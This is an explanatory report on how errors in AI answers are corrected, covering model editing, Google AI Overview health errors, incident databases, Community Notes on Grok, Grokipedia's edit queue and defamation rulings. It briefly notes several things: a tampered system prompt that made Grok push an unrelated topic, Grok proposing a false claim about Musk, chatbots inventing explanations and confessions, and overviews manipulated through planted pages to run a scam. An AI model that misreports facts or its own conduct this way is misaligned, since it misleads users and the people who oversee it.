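The system's instructions are text that the company adds to every conversation, so they suit general rules, such as "give the date of any price you quote", better than corrections to individual facts, which would soon make a very long list. A bad change also spreads at once. In May 2025 an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions led it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI then began publishing the instructions, as Anthropic already did for Claude's apps, so outsiders can see some of the changes to them.

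### Editing one fact inside a model

Model editing changes a fact in the model itself without retraining it. The best-known method comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat part of the model as a lookup table, in which a grid of numbers $W$ turns a pattern $k$, which represents a subject, into a pattern $v$, which carries facts about that subject:

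$$Wk \approx v$$

Take a model that still names Francis as the current pope. The engineers find the pattern $k_*$ that the model uses for "the current pope", then work out the pattern $v_*$ that would make it answer "Leo XIV". In simplified form, the edit is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}k_*}$$

The new grid turns $k_*$ into exactly $v_*$, so the model now names Leo. But the same grid also stores facts about other subjects. For another subject with pattern $k$, the output shifts by

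$$(v_* - Wk_*) \times \frac{k_*^{\top}k}{k_*^{\top}k_*}$$

The fraction measures how much the two patterns overlap. If "the Archbishop of Canterbury" has an overlap of 0.1 with "the current pope", it gets a tenth of the change. That is probably too little to alter any answer, but each of a thousand edits would leave a small change like this. The full method reduces the overlap by taking into account which patterns are common, but can't eliminate it.

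The edit can also change too little. If the engineers change only the current pope's name, the model may still answer Buenos Aires instead of Chicago when asked where he was born. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) found that editing methods often failed on such connected facts. Giving the model the new fact along with the question worked better.

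*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier tests had greatly overstated how well model editing works, largely because they fed the model parts of the correct answer as it wrote. Under more realistic conditions, edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 96.8% in the earlier style of test. When the researchers made edits one after another, the methods failed badly by 1,000 edits. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could easily receive that many error reports in a day.

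These experiments used fairly small open models, and newer methods do more to protect unrelated facts, so the figures may be too pessimistic for the best current systems. Still, no large provider seems to have said that it corrects its public chatbot this way. Retraining avoids accumulating small edits, but any copies of the old claim in the training data still work against the correction.

### The liver test

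In early 2025 the British Liver Trust, a charity, found a problem with Google's AI Overview for the question "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a report that the membership body compiled with two large charities, explains that the figures were accurate only for adult men and that the overview didn't allow for differences of sex, age and ethnicity. Three of its sources were American and one was Indian, although laboratories in those countries use different standards from those in Britain.

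The overview also did not mention that people with serious liver disease can have normal results, so a reader might skip a follow-up appointment. The error was mostly an omission, which a patient would have had little chance of noticing.

The Patient Information Forum presented the report to Google in July 2025, according to its *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*. It later worked with the Guardian, which published an investigation of several health overviews in early January 2026. On Sunday 11 January the newspaper reported that Google had removed the overviews for the liver question and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Neither search produced an overview that Tuesday, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026).

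Google therefore acted about six months after it received the charities' report but at most ten days after the newspaper story. The timing suggests that the publicity did more than the report to make Google act, although Google may already have been working on the problem. It told reporters that it doesn't comment on individual removals.

Rewording the question got around the removal. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reports that "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test) still produced overviews. Google said it was reviewing them. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) says these overviews contained the same incorrect information. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust was more cautious, calling the answers to reworded questions "potentially misleading".

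Google treated other examples from the investigation differently. One overview had wrongly presented the Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. When a journalist tried the search while reporting *'We work to make broad improvements'* for Tom's Guide, an overview still appeared, but it now made the distinction. Since overviews vary from one search to the next, Google may have fixed the error, or that search may just have produced a better answer.

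Google defended an overview that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Pancreatic Cancer UK had complained about the same advice in the 2025 report, because many patients need those foods to keep up their weight for treatment. Google told Tom's Guide that the subject was "nuanced" and that the overview cited reputable sources. Its clinicians had reviewed the Guardian's examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". Google added that many of the examples were incomplete and therefore hard to assess. That is a fair complaint about screenshots, but Google has the full answers and could have published them with its clinicians' findings.

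The British Liver Trust (2026) welcomed the change as proof that feedback from experts can work. By November the charity, now renamed Liver UK (2026), had joined others in asking the British government for safety standards for AI health information and proper monitoring of its effects on patients.

### Correcting the source and waiting

While the liver overview was still up, another charity, the MS Society, fixed an error in a different overview without Google's help. The overview had suggested that secondary progressive multiple sclerosis follows primary progressive multiple sclerosis, but they are separate diagnoses with different treatments. The charity published a web page that answered the question directly, and the overview then gave the right answer. The Patient Information Forum notes that somebody had caught the error only by chance, and that overstretched charities can't keep doing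 this.

This works because an AI Overview is partly a search result. Google explained in its 2024 blog post *AI Overviews* that its search system finds relevant pages and that the feature should show only information backed by top results. A clear new page can therefore change the answer once Google has indexed it and ranks it highly enough. Semrush's *How Feature Upvote fixed Google's wrong AI Overview answer* describes a software firm that, within days, got Google to recognize that its product had an API, a way for other programs to connect to it. Semrush sells tools for this kind of work, so it has little reason to publicize failed attempts.

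Correcting a page is less effective when other websites have copied it. The health company Bupa found that a dental website had copied one of its articles and that Google's summary cited that website instead of Bupa. If Bupa had corrected its own page, the old text would have stayed on the dental website, just as an abandoned motorway stayed on a website that used an old map.

Sometimes a wrong AI answer has no false web page behind it to correct. An AI Overview stated that the Lullaby Trust, which gives advice on safe sleep for babies, had collaborated with the manufacturer Purflo on a baby bed. The charity had never worked with Purflo and couldn't find the claim on either organisation's site or anywhere else online, so it concluded that the AI had made it up.

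The trust could publish a denial and hope that Google retrieves it. Something similar may have happened with the MS Society's page, since the charity suspected that the AI had inferred the wrong order from the words "primary" and "secondary". But nobody can publish denials in advance for every false claim a model might make. A chatbot that answers without searching the web won't be affected by the denial until its makers train a new version on it.

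The same openness helps people who want to plant errors. In *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports the FBI's allegation that an Oregon man used manipulated overviews to pose as an NFL player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. If Google made its overviews pick up new pages faster, both corrections and planted errors would appear sooner.

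### One update for everyone

Google responded to criticism of its health overviews by saying that it works "to make broad improvements". AI companies are probably right that fixing answers one at a time can't keep up. When a Wikipedia editor corrects a sentence about liver tests, the article on kidney tests stays the same, but training a model to mention that normal ranges vary by age and sex could improve its answers about both, in every language, even for people who never reported anything.

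Oumi measured an improvement between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 that amounts to 60,000 fewer wrong results per million searches like those in its test, far more than volunteers could fix by hand. But the same change also made overviews less likely to match their sources.

A general improvement also doesn't show that a particular error is gone. To check that, outsiders would need the reported question, the answers from before and after the update, and the dates and model versions. They would also need to see many other wordings, since the liver repair failed on an abbreviation. If a tester asks $n$ times and never sees the error, the highest error rate $p$ that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

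$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 300 test answers is misleading, the true rate of misleading answers is probably below 1%. This holds only if the test questions resemble what people ask, which Google could check against its search logs. Even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 misleading answers in a million searches.

The companies' own automated checks may miss real corrections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases where user feedback had led Gemini to fix an error that it otherwise left in place. They asked a stronger AI model which of the two answers was better. It chose the corrected answer in only 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases from real conversations, apparently because it gave too much weight to style. A company that relied on such a judge could discard the user reports that had worked.

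Outsiders would also need answers to questions that the old model got right. If they tested only the reported errors, an update that corrected the liver ranges but introduced a wrong dose elsewhere would look like a success.

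## Is there any public record of errors in AI answers?

AI companies keep their users' error reports private. As of December 2026, five other systems make some AI errors public or let outsiders correct them, but none tracks an ordinary factual error in a private chatbot answer from the first report to its correction.

| System | Who can report | What the public sees | Must the provider respond? | Does the answer change? |
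|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Entries on harm and near harm | No | Only if the company decides to act |
| OECD monitor | Mainly journalists, through their articles | Entries on harm and possible harm | No | Only if the company decides to act |
| Bug bounties | Mainly security researchers | Some flaws, after disclosure | Depends on the policy | Rarely, since most exclude false answers |
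| Community Notes on Grok's replies | Any notes contributor | The note, if raters agree on it | No | No, but a visible note corrects it |
| Grokipedia | Registered users | Suggestions and Grok's decisions | No | Yes, if Grok approves |

### Databases of harm

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports of the same event into one numbered entry. They accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says the founder, Sean McGregor, took the idea from aviation, where people report incidents so that others can learn from them.

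The database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 entries that editors added between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1618. An entry can appear days, months or years after the event. Of the 119 dated entries between numbers 1471 and 1592, 47 concern events from before 2026, so they were added at least four months late. Part of that delay comes from thorough editing. After AI-generated videos appeared around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched older local news and added cases that foreign media had missed.

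The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, also builds a collection from news articles. The collection had about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, roughly twelve times the other database's July total, but it also counts hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. Its newest entry was from 2 December, so it probably picks up news within days of publication, though there may also be a delay between the event and the first news article.

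Both collections focus on harm, and a wrong date in a chatbot's answer seldom causes harm that makes the news. Two false answers from Atherton's list did get entries. Gemini and Grok reportedly misidentified a real photograph of a graveyard after a strike on an Iranian school, and Grok reportedly classified a real video of Benjamin Netanyahu as a deepfake. Both answers were about a war that journalists were already covering closely. The gardener's failed yams would arguably qualify for an entry too, but someone would have to know to report them.

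The EBU and BBC test alone found about 540 answers with significant accuracy problems (20% of 2,709), while the AI Incident Database added 148 entries of all kinds in three months. The mix of entries is also a poor guide to how often chatbots are wrong. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share of incidents caused by systems lacking capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all incidents. The share caused by lack of capability or robustness could fall even if wrong answers became more common, because deepfakes attract more reports.

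### A number for every flaw

AI answers have no public register of errors like the one for software security flaws. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has given numbers to publicly disclosed flaws. CVE-2021-44228 is a severe flaw in a widely used logging program called Log4j, and anyone who sees that number in both a news story and a software update knows they concern the same flaw. Customers can also use the number to ask a company about the flaw, though the company isn't obliged to fix it. If AI errors had numbers, the ten readers who each spotted the same false claim among 10,000 answers could find out about each other.

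The nearest equivalent for AI is the AI Vulnerability Database, which also gives each flaw its own number. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public vulnerability entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. The database covers flaws that arise while developers build a system, so it wouldn't list a false answer from a chatbot already in use.

AI errors are harder to catalog than software flaws. An engineer can usually trace a software flaw to particular code and reproduce it, but AI answers vary from one attempt to the next. A useful entry would need to include the incorrect claim, the prompts that produce it, how often it appears and the model version.

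*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, calls for standard flaw reports, legal protection for good-faith researchers and shared disclosure. Shared disclosure matters because several companies' models can have the same flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a central office could pass on the reports. Each report would carry tags, and organizations would subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to "Llama 3.3", one of its models.

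A working version of part of this proposal now exists. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organizations. OpenAI's form for reporting content, probably the one ordinary users are most likely to find, did none of these.

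The systems also collected very different information, with 7 fields on one form and 53 on another. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model's version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through the company's own website or another firm's product. Most forms collected only the model's name.

FLARE-AI is a form that collects these details and can send one report to several companies and databases. It has six required questions and shows others only when relevant. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, so a user could presumably report a false answer. But it doesn't publish the reports itself, and the June 2026 paper presented it as an early demo. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it, which is encouraging but doesn't commit them to answering every report.

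A public register of ordinary factual errors could be simpler than CVE in one respect. Security researchers often wait for a repair before they publish a flaw, because criminals could exploit it in the meantime. A chatbot's wrong date for a battle is hard to exploit, so a register could publish most factual errors immediately and warn readers while the company works on them. False claims about private individuals would need more care, since publishing them would spread them.

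Legal protection, often called a *safe harbour*, matters to researchers who send a chatbot thousands of automated questions to measure how often it makes errors, because the company might suspend their accounts or sue. Someone who reports a single wrong answer hardly needs it. Xu and colleagues designed their software partly to keep Google from blocking it. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still recommended safe harbours against lawsuits and suspensions. It pointed out that companies could promise most of this in their own terms without waiting for a law.

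### Why bug bounties leave out false answers

Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for these programmes and unpaid equivalents at 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no way to report a flaw, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

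Of the policies that addressed model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by asking it questions, 90% accepted reports of it. Only 17% of the policies that addressed hallucinations accepted reports of them. Just 48 of the 264 companies studied mentioned AI flaws at all, so at most about eight accepted reports of hallucinations. Some companies may have changed their rules since the study.

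Google can reasonably decline to pay for these reports. Finding a serious security flaw usually takes skill, but Xu and colleagues found unsupported claims in most AI Overviews, so if Google paid for each report, people could earn money just by running searches. But a company can publish reports and respond to them without paying for them, as Wikipedia's volunteers do with complaints on talk pages.

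### Notes under Grok's replies

When an X user replies to a post with "@grok is this true?", Grok usually answers within seconds in a public post. Community Notes contributors can propose a note on that answer, as they could on a person's post. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment in how people publicly correct AI answers.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the notes on Grok's own replies, or traced what happened after one appeared. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied the posts that people asked Grok about in January and February 2026. A note was visible on 3.3% of the 29,294 posts that were not replies, and on only one of the 5,384 that were.

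Grok's answers are also replies. If they received visible notes at the same rate, about one in 5,000 would have one. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single note and Grok may attract more scrutiny than an ordinary user. But Wack and Warren cite research showing that Grok's answers often reach only small audiences, so few contributors may see them.

Researchers could settle the question with X's public data. The October 2026 release contains more than 3.1 million notes, which can be matched to posts by ID number. *Asking Grok* (2026) did this for 69,157 posts that people had asked Grok about and found limited overlap with Community Notes. Researchers could do the same with Grok's replies, then check whether Grok still made the same claim after a note appeared.

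Even a visible note would correct only one reply. Grok writes a new reply for the next person who asks, so contributors would have to write or extend a note for each reply.

On X, a note can appear only if it calls a post misleading, so contributors can't display one that confirms a post is true. In Wack and Warren's study, contributors had still written 2,981 notes saying that posts were true. When Grok reportedly called the real Netanyahu video a deepfake, a note could have corrected Grok's reply, but no visible note on the video itself could have confirmed that it was real. People who saw only the video would have missed the correction.

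It can also be hard to tell whether Grok made an error. In an earlier study that Wack and Warren describe, Grok's answers agreed with a professional fact-checker's on 57.9% of posts, but the fact-checkers agreed with each other on only 59.3%. Checking is harder still because only 30.4% of Grok's answers in the 2026 data named a source or gave a link, while most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches.

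Public replies at least let outsiders keep their own records. Indicator runs a public tracker of the posts that people most often ask Grok to check. For each post, it shows how many people asked, Grok's median reply, and whether anyone has proposed a Community Note.

### Grokipedia's edit queue

Grokipedia, which xAI launched in October 2025, is an encyclopedia that Grok writes, partly by copying and rewriting Wikipedia. Unlike a chatbot, it shows every reader the same text, so one correction reaches all of them. Outsiders can also inspect it in bulk. *What did Elon change?* (2025) collected 883,858 articles, or 99.8% of the total, within days of the launch.

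A reader who finds an error in Grokipedia can select the passage and suggest a change. The suggestion goes into a public queue, where Grok approves or rejects it. Grok also explains its decision, according to *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026). Chatbot companies don't promise a decision or an explanation for ordinary error reports.

*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes during the first few months, and that Grok had approved 76.5% of factual edits before the queue stopped. Columbia Journalism Review's earlier analysis, *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), found that Grok accepted 70% of human suggestions and two thirds of its own. By then Grok was submitting more than three quarters of all suggestions.

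These rates don't show how often Grok's decisions were correct, and nobody seems to have checked a random sample of them. Grok wrote the articles, so it may repeat the same mistake when it reviews a correction. It also suggested adding at least one false claim. The day after new files on Jeffrey Epstein came out, it proposed adding that the files had never mentioned Elon Musk, though they mentioned him several times.

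Decisions on suggestions stopped on 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson examined 225,496 suggestions and found 13,002 still waiting in August, including requests to mention that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. They also compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after 24 April and found no changes in the text. The unanswered suggestions made up about 6% of the total, so they would hardly have affected the overall median waiting time, even though nobody who wrote in after 24 April had received an answer.

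The record of past decisions had become unreliable too. Grokipedia seems to have rewritten its articles in March, and the log then listed many approved suggestions as rejected because the original passages could no longer be found. All ten launch-week suggestions for the actress Prunella Scales had been approved, but the log later showed nine of them as rejected, although the article seemed to include the changes. An approval rate calculated from the later log would therefore be very different from one calculated before the rewrite.

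Nobody at xAI publicly explained the stoppage. One frequent contributor wrote that someone he believed was an employee had acknowledged his complaint but couldn't say when reviews would resume. Thirteen frequent contributors had made 42.6% of all human suggestions.

Grok resumed processing suggestions in late September, five months after it stopped. IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a redesigned page for following live edits, the old one having stopped working by March. It is unclear how much of the backlog Grok has cleared.

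Many errors remain in Grokipedia. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) found 32 in the article about himself, which was labeled "fact-checked by Grok", and judged seven of them to be hallucinations. A second article mixed his career with that of a baseball player of the same name. He found no errors in his Wikipedia biography, though at 700 words it was an eighth as long as the Grokipedia article. One biography is a tiny sample, but PolitiFact, the fact-checking site that Adair founded, had reported similar problems a year earlier. The text that Grokipedia added to Wikipedia's often cited no sources, or cited sources that didn't support it.

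Other AI systems use Grokipedia as a source. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia. A ChatGPT user who traced a false claim to Grokipedia that summer could have suggested a correction there, but Grok wouldn't have reviewed it before September.

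## Who can be made to answer for an uncorrected error?

People who left suggestions in Grokipedia's stalled queue could not force xAI to answer them. When an error does harm, some people can turn to a court or a regulator. Their chances depend on who wrote the false statement and, even more, on whom it harms.

### Hosts of other people's words

Section 230, a 1996 American law, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. A person defamed on Wikipedia can sue the editor who wrote the sentence, but almost never the Wikimedia Foundation. The law has exceptions, such as copyright claims and federal crimes, but none for errors.

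A host keeps this immunity even after someone tells it that a post is false. In 1995 an anonymous user of AOL, then a large internet provider, posted fake advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. The advertisements gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them and began to receive death threats. Zeran complained to AOL, which refused to publish a retraction, and new advertisements kept appearing. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that he couldn't hold AOL liable even for posts it knew about. The judges reasoned that if complaints made hosts liable, hosts would tend to delete whatever people complained about, whether or not it was true.

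European Union law gives hosts less protection. According to *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), an article by the German law firm SKW Schwarz, hosts are usually liable for other people's content only if they know it is illegal and fail to remove or block it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, requires hosts to offer an easy way to report illegal content but rules out any general duty to monitor what users post.

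The protection is even weaker for personal data. In December 2025 the EU's highest court ruled against Russmedia, which ran a Romanian marketplace website where somebody had posted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services. Russmedia deleted it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The court held that under data protection law the company should have checked such a sensitive advertisement before publishing it.

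None of this helps with most errors, because publishing a false statement is seldom illegal. Nobody could have used either system to make Wikipedia remove the false story about the toaster's inventor, since it damaged no one's reputation. Hosts can also comply with the law by deleting a whole paragraph, even if half of it was accurate. The law requires them to remove statements but not to correct them, so correction is left to the volunteers.

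Section 230 fits AI answers poorly. The law protects a company that passes on information from another provider, but a chatbot's maker supplies the system that composes the answer. American courts have hardly tested whether the law covers chatbots, partly because OpenAI didn't rely on Section 230 in its best-known defamation case. A German court has dealt with a similar question in much more detail.

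### The publisher and the scam warning

Verlagshaus24 is the online shop of a Munich publisher with 12 imprints. When someone typed its name into Google in January 2026, the search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". On 20 January, a search for both words produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the firm lured customers into subscriptions, kept demanding money after they had paid, and changed its name to be harder to trace. A second search on 26 January produced a further claim about bills for phone calls that had never taken place.

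The AI had apparently mixed up the publisher with other companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about one of those companies, but the warning didn't mention the publisher.

On 2 February the publisher and its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history, had a lawyer demand by letter and email that Google stop. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. The two companies resubmitted the complaint through the form. On 10 February a search still returned an overview with similar main points. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

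The false overviews had stopped appearing by the court hearing on 23 April, and newer ones included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The correction therefore came between 21 and 93 days after the first known sighting. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning, so it is unclear whether the complaint contributed to it.

On 28 May the Regional Court Munich I, in case 26 O 869/26, ordered Google to stop spreading eight claims about the publisher and seven about GeraMond. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000. The order is an interim injunction, which a court can issue quickly but which does not award damages.

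### Whose statement is an AI Overview?

For years, German courts had held search engines responsible for a false page in their results only after someone reported an obvious violation of the law. Google argued that the same rule should apply here because the overview merely displayed other people's information. It said the complaint hadn't shown an obvious violation, and that it couldn't know whether the publisher had links to the other companies. It also cited bad customer reviews of the shop as evidence that some of the claims had a basis.

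The court rejected this in LG München I (2026). It pointed out that the overview answered the question in its own words and order, from the opening "Yes" to the advice on what customers should do. The court attributed the answer to Google because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The judges gave even more weight to the claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, such as the supposed connection to the other companies. The publisher couldn't sue the owners of those pages for something they had never written. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, the publisher might have had no remedy against anyone for a false claim that took some work to disprove.

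Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges compared users who don't check to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. A publisher can still be liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if a careful reader could have found the truth inside. The judges added that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link, which seems right, since most people don't.

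The court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, but held that once the publisher had complained, Google should have compared the overview with its sources, even if the violation wasn't obvious. Xu and colleagues automated this kind of comparison, so Google would struggle to argue that it is impractical. The law firm Grünecker suggests in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that this part of the ruling may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement the overview was. It would also matter more for ordinary corrections, because it sets out what a company must do when someone reports an error.

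Google also had to show that the damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews weren't enough. The court treated some other claims, such as the one about dubious practices, as opinions, which German law protects much more strongly. But it found that these opinions rested on false facts, and it gave them less weight because an algorithm had produced them and no person held them.

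According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the publisher and its subsidiary lost on two points. They had objected to a claim that they worked with a debt collection agency, but they hadn't disproved it, and the court didn't consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it. They had also objected to a claim that they sold subscriptions and collected money in a dubious way. The overview had used nearly those words, but about "a known scam" that the shop's customers should beware of. The court considered the claim about the publishers at most an inference that readers might draw. Someone deciding whether to buy a magazine might miss that distinction. The two companies each had to pay 10% of the court costs, and Google the other 80%.

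Google still faced the order after the false text disappeared, because its system could produce the same claims again and Google hadn't signed a promise backed by a penalty. The order covers repetition, so it is more useful than a single deletion. But the publisher still has to find any repetition and save a copy, and it could easily miss one because overviews vary between searches.

Google announced in June that it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). No appeal ruling seems to have appeared by early December.

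### Other German rulings

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, an article on a University of Oxford law blog, Vetrugno considers the Munich decision alongside rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm and sees the courts converging. But a Berlin court ruled in Google's favour four days after the Munich decision.

| Court and date | What the AI wrote | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | An AI Overview on a medical subject, which a surgeon disputed | Competition | A false overview could be unlawful, but this one wasn't false |
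| Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | Grok's false claim that the campaign group Campact lived on taxpayers' money | Personality rights | Interim injunction |
| Hamm, 12 May 2026 | A clinic's chatbot gave two doctors specialist titles they didn't hold | Unfair competition | The clinic must stop, but may appeal |
| Munich, 28 May 2026 | AI Overviews linked a publisher to scams | Personality rights of companies | Interim injunction, and Google plans to appeal |
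| Berlin, 1 June 2026 | AI answers listed cheap imitations of branded perfumes | Trademarks and unfair competition | Google won |

The defendant in Hamm was the clinic, not the maker of an AI model. The clinic's chatbot was supposed to arrange appointments and answer questions (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*). The court rejected the clinic's argument that the chatbot was a third party. A business that puts a chatbot on its website may therefore have to answer for errors that it can't repair in the underlying model, although it can switch the chatbot off. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, whose decision would carry more weight than any of these rulings.

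In the Berlin case, LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume distributor wanted Google to stop naming its brands next to cheaper "scent twins". The court found that users would see the AI text as search information, not as Google's own advertising. As SKW Schwarz explains, the text largely matched the ordinary search results, and each statement linked to its source.

Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that making providers answer for every generated sentence would encourage them to suppress too much. That risk is real, and Google already withholds overviews for some searches. But SKW Schwarz is probably right that the two rulings don't have to conflict. The Berlin judges were deciding whether Google had used a trademark in its own marketing, and they could find that it hadn't and still treat an invented accusation as Google's statement.

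The Munich overview contained claims that no source had made, while the Berlin text stayed close to its sources. The harder case, between these two, is an overview that faithfully summarizes a false web page, as one did with the April Fools' article about microscopic bees. Part of the Munich court's reasoning no longer applies there, because the injured person could sue the page's owner. A court might still find that Google had made the claim its own by answering "Yes".

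### What a complaint changes in American law

A German court can prohibit a false statement without finding fault, so the Munich publisher didn't have to prove that Google had been careless. American defamation suits mostly seek money, and judges rarely order someone to stop speaking before a case is over. The plaintiff also has to show fault. Public figures have to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence, a lack of reasonable care.

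Fault is difficult to prove with an AI answer, because no employee wrote the sentence or read it before the user did. A complaint can show that the company knew about the error. Malice in a printed newspaper depends on what the editors knew when they published, so a complaint the next morning comes too late to prove it. But a chatbot writes a new answer each time someone asks. If it repeats a false accusation a month after the victim complained, the company has arguably published the accusation again, this time after a warning.

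A complaint isn't proof. People also object to true statements, and a company may read a complaint and honestly disbelieve it. Under the rule, a company could also benefit from leaving complaints unread, though the US Supreme Court has held that deliberately avoiding the truth can count as malice.

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI over a false claim ChatGPT made about him, without first complaining to the company. In 2023 a journalist had given ChatGPT a link to a different lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open links, then invented a summary in which Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon realized this was false and didn't publish it.

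In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It found that, given ChatGPT's warnings, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. It also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent or acted with actual malice, and that he had suffered no loss. Because he hadn't asked for a correction, Georgia law barred him from punitive damages in any case. No appeal seems to have followed. The Georgia court relied on warnings in a way that the Munich court refused to, but the journalist had far more reason to be suspicious than someone reading a summary at the top of a search page.

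Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger claim to have been harmed. It sued Google in March 2025 over a false statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading this, and it is seeking at least $110 million. After a dispute over which court should hear the case, the lawsuit returned to Minnesota state court. There seems to be no public verdict or settlement.

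The activist Robby Starbuck has brought two suits that depend much more on warnings. Meta's AI had generated false claims that he was at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He told Meta about the error in August 2024 and sued in April 2025, alleging that the false claims had continued. Meta settled in August 2025, and Starbuck became an adviser to the company on political bias in AI. Few other users could hope for such a response, and because the case was settled, it produced no ruling for them to rely on.

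In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google for at least $15 million over false accusations by its models, including accusations of sexual assault. He says the accusations continued after he warned the company. Google replied that most of the claims concerned errors in Bard, an early chatbot, and that it had dealt with those errors in 2023. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed to have the case thrown out on 24 July 2026. The case can continue, but the court has not decided that Google is liable.

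Starbuck also has an unusual argument for actual malice, which Calvert (2026) discusses in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. According to the complaint, Google's AI generated a response to Starbuck saying that the company had deliberately set out to damage him. This is poor evidence of what anyone at Google intended, because a chatbot can generate a false confession as easily as a false accusation. Erdal found that ChatGPT generated made-up explanations for its own errors. Dated warnings that Google received and didn't act on would be much better evidence.

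### The right to accurate personal data

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can demand that an organization correct wrong personal data about them without having to show that the error damaged their reputation. The organization must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong data without delay. It should normally answer a demand within a month, or within three months in complicated cases. If it refuses, the person can complain to a national regulator, which can order a correction or impose a fine of up to 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

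Under the GDPR, an organization that corrects someone's data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A chatbot company that took this literally would have to notify each user who had received a false answer about that person. Meta does something similar for Community Notes, but no AI company seems to do it for wrong answers.

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna, complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had told him it couldn't correct the date. It could block his name, but this would also have hidden accurate information about him. The error was trivial, which made it a good test, because nobody could dispute the facts or claim that the public had an interest in the wrong date.

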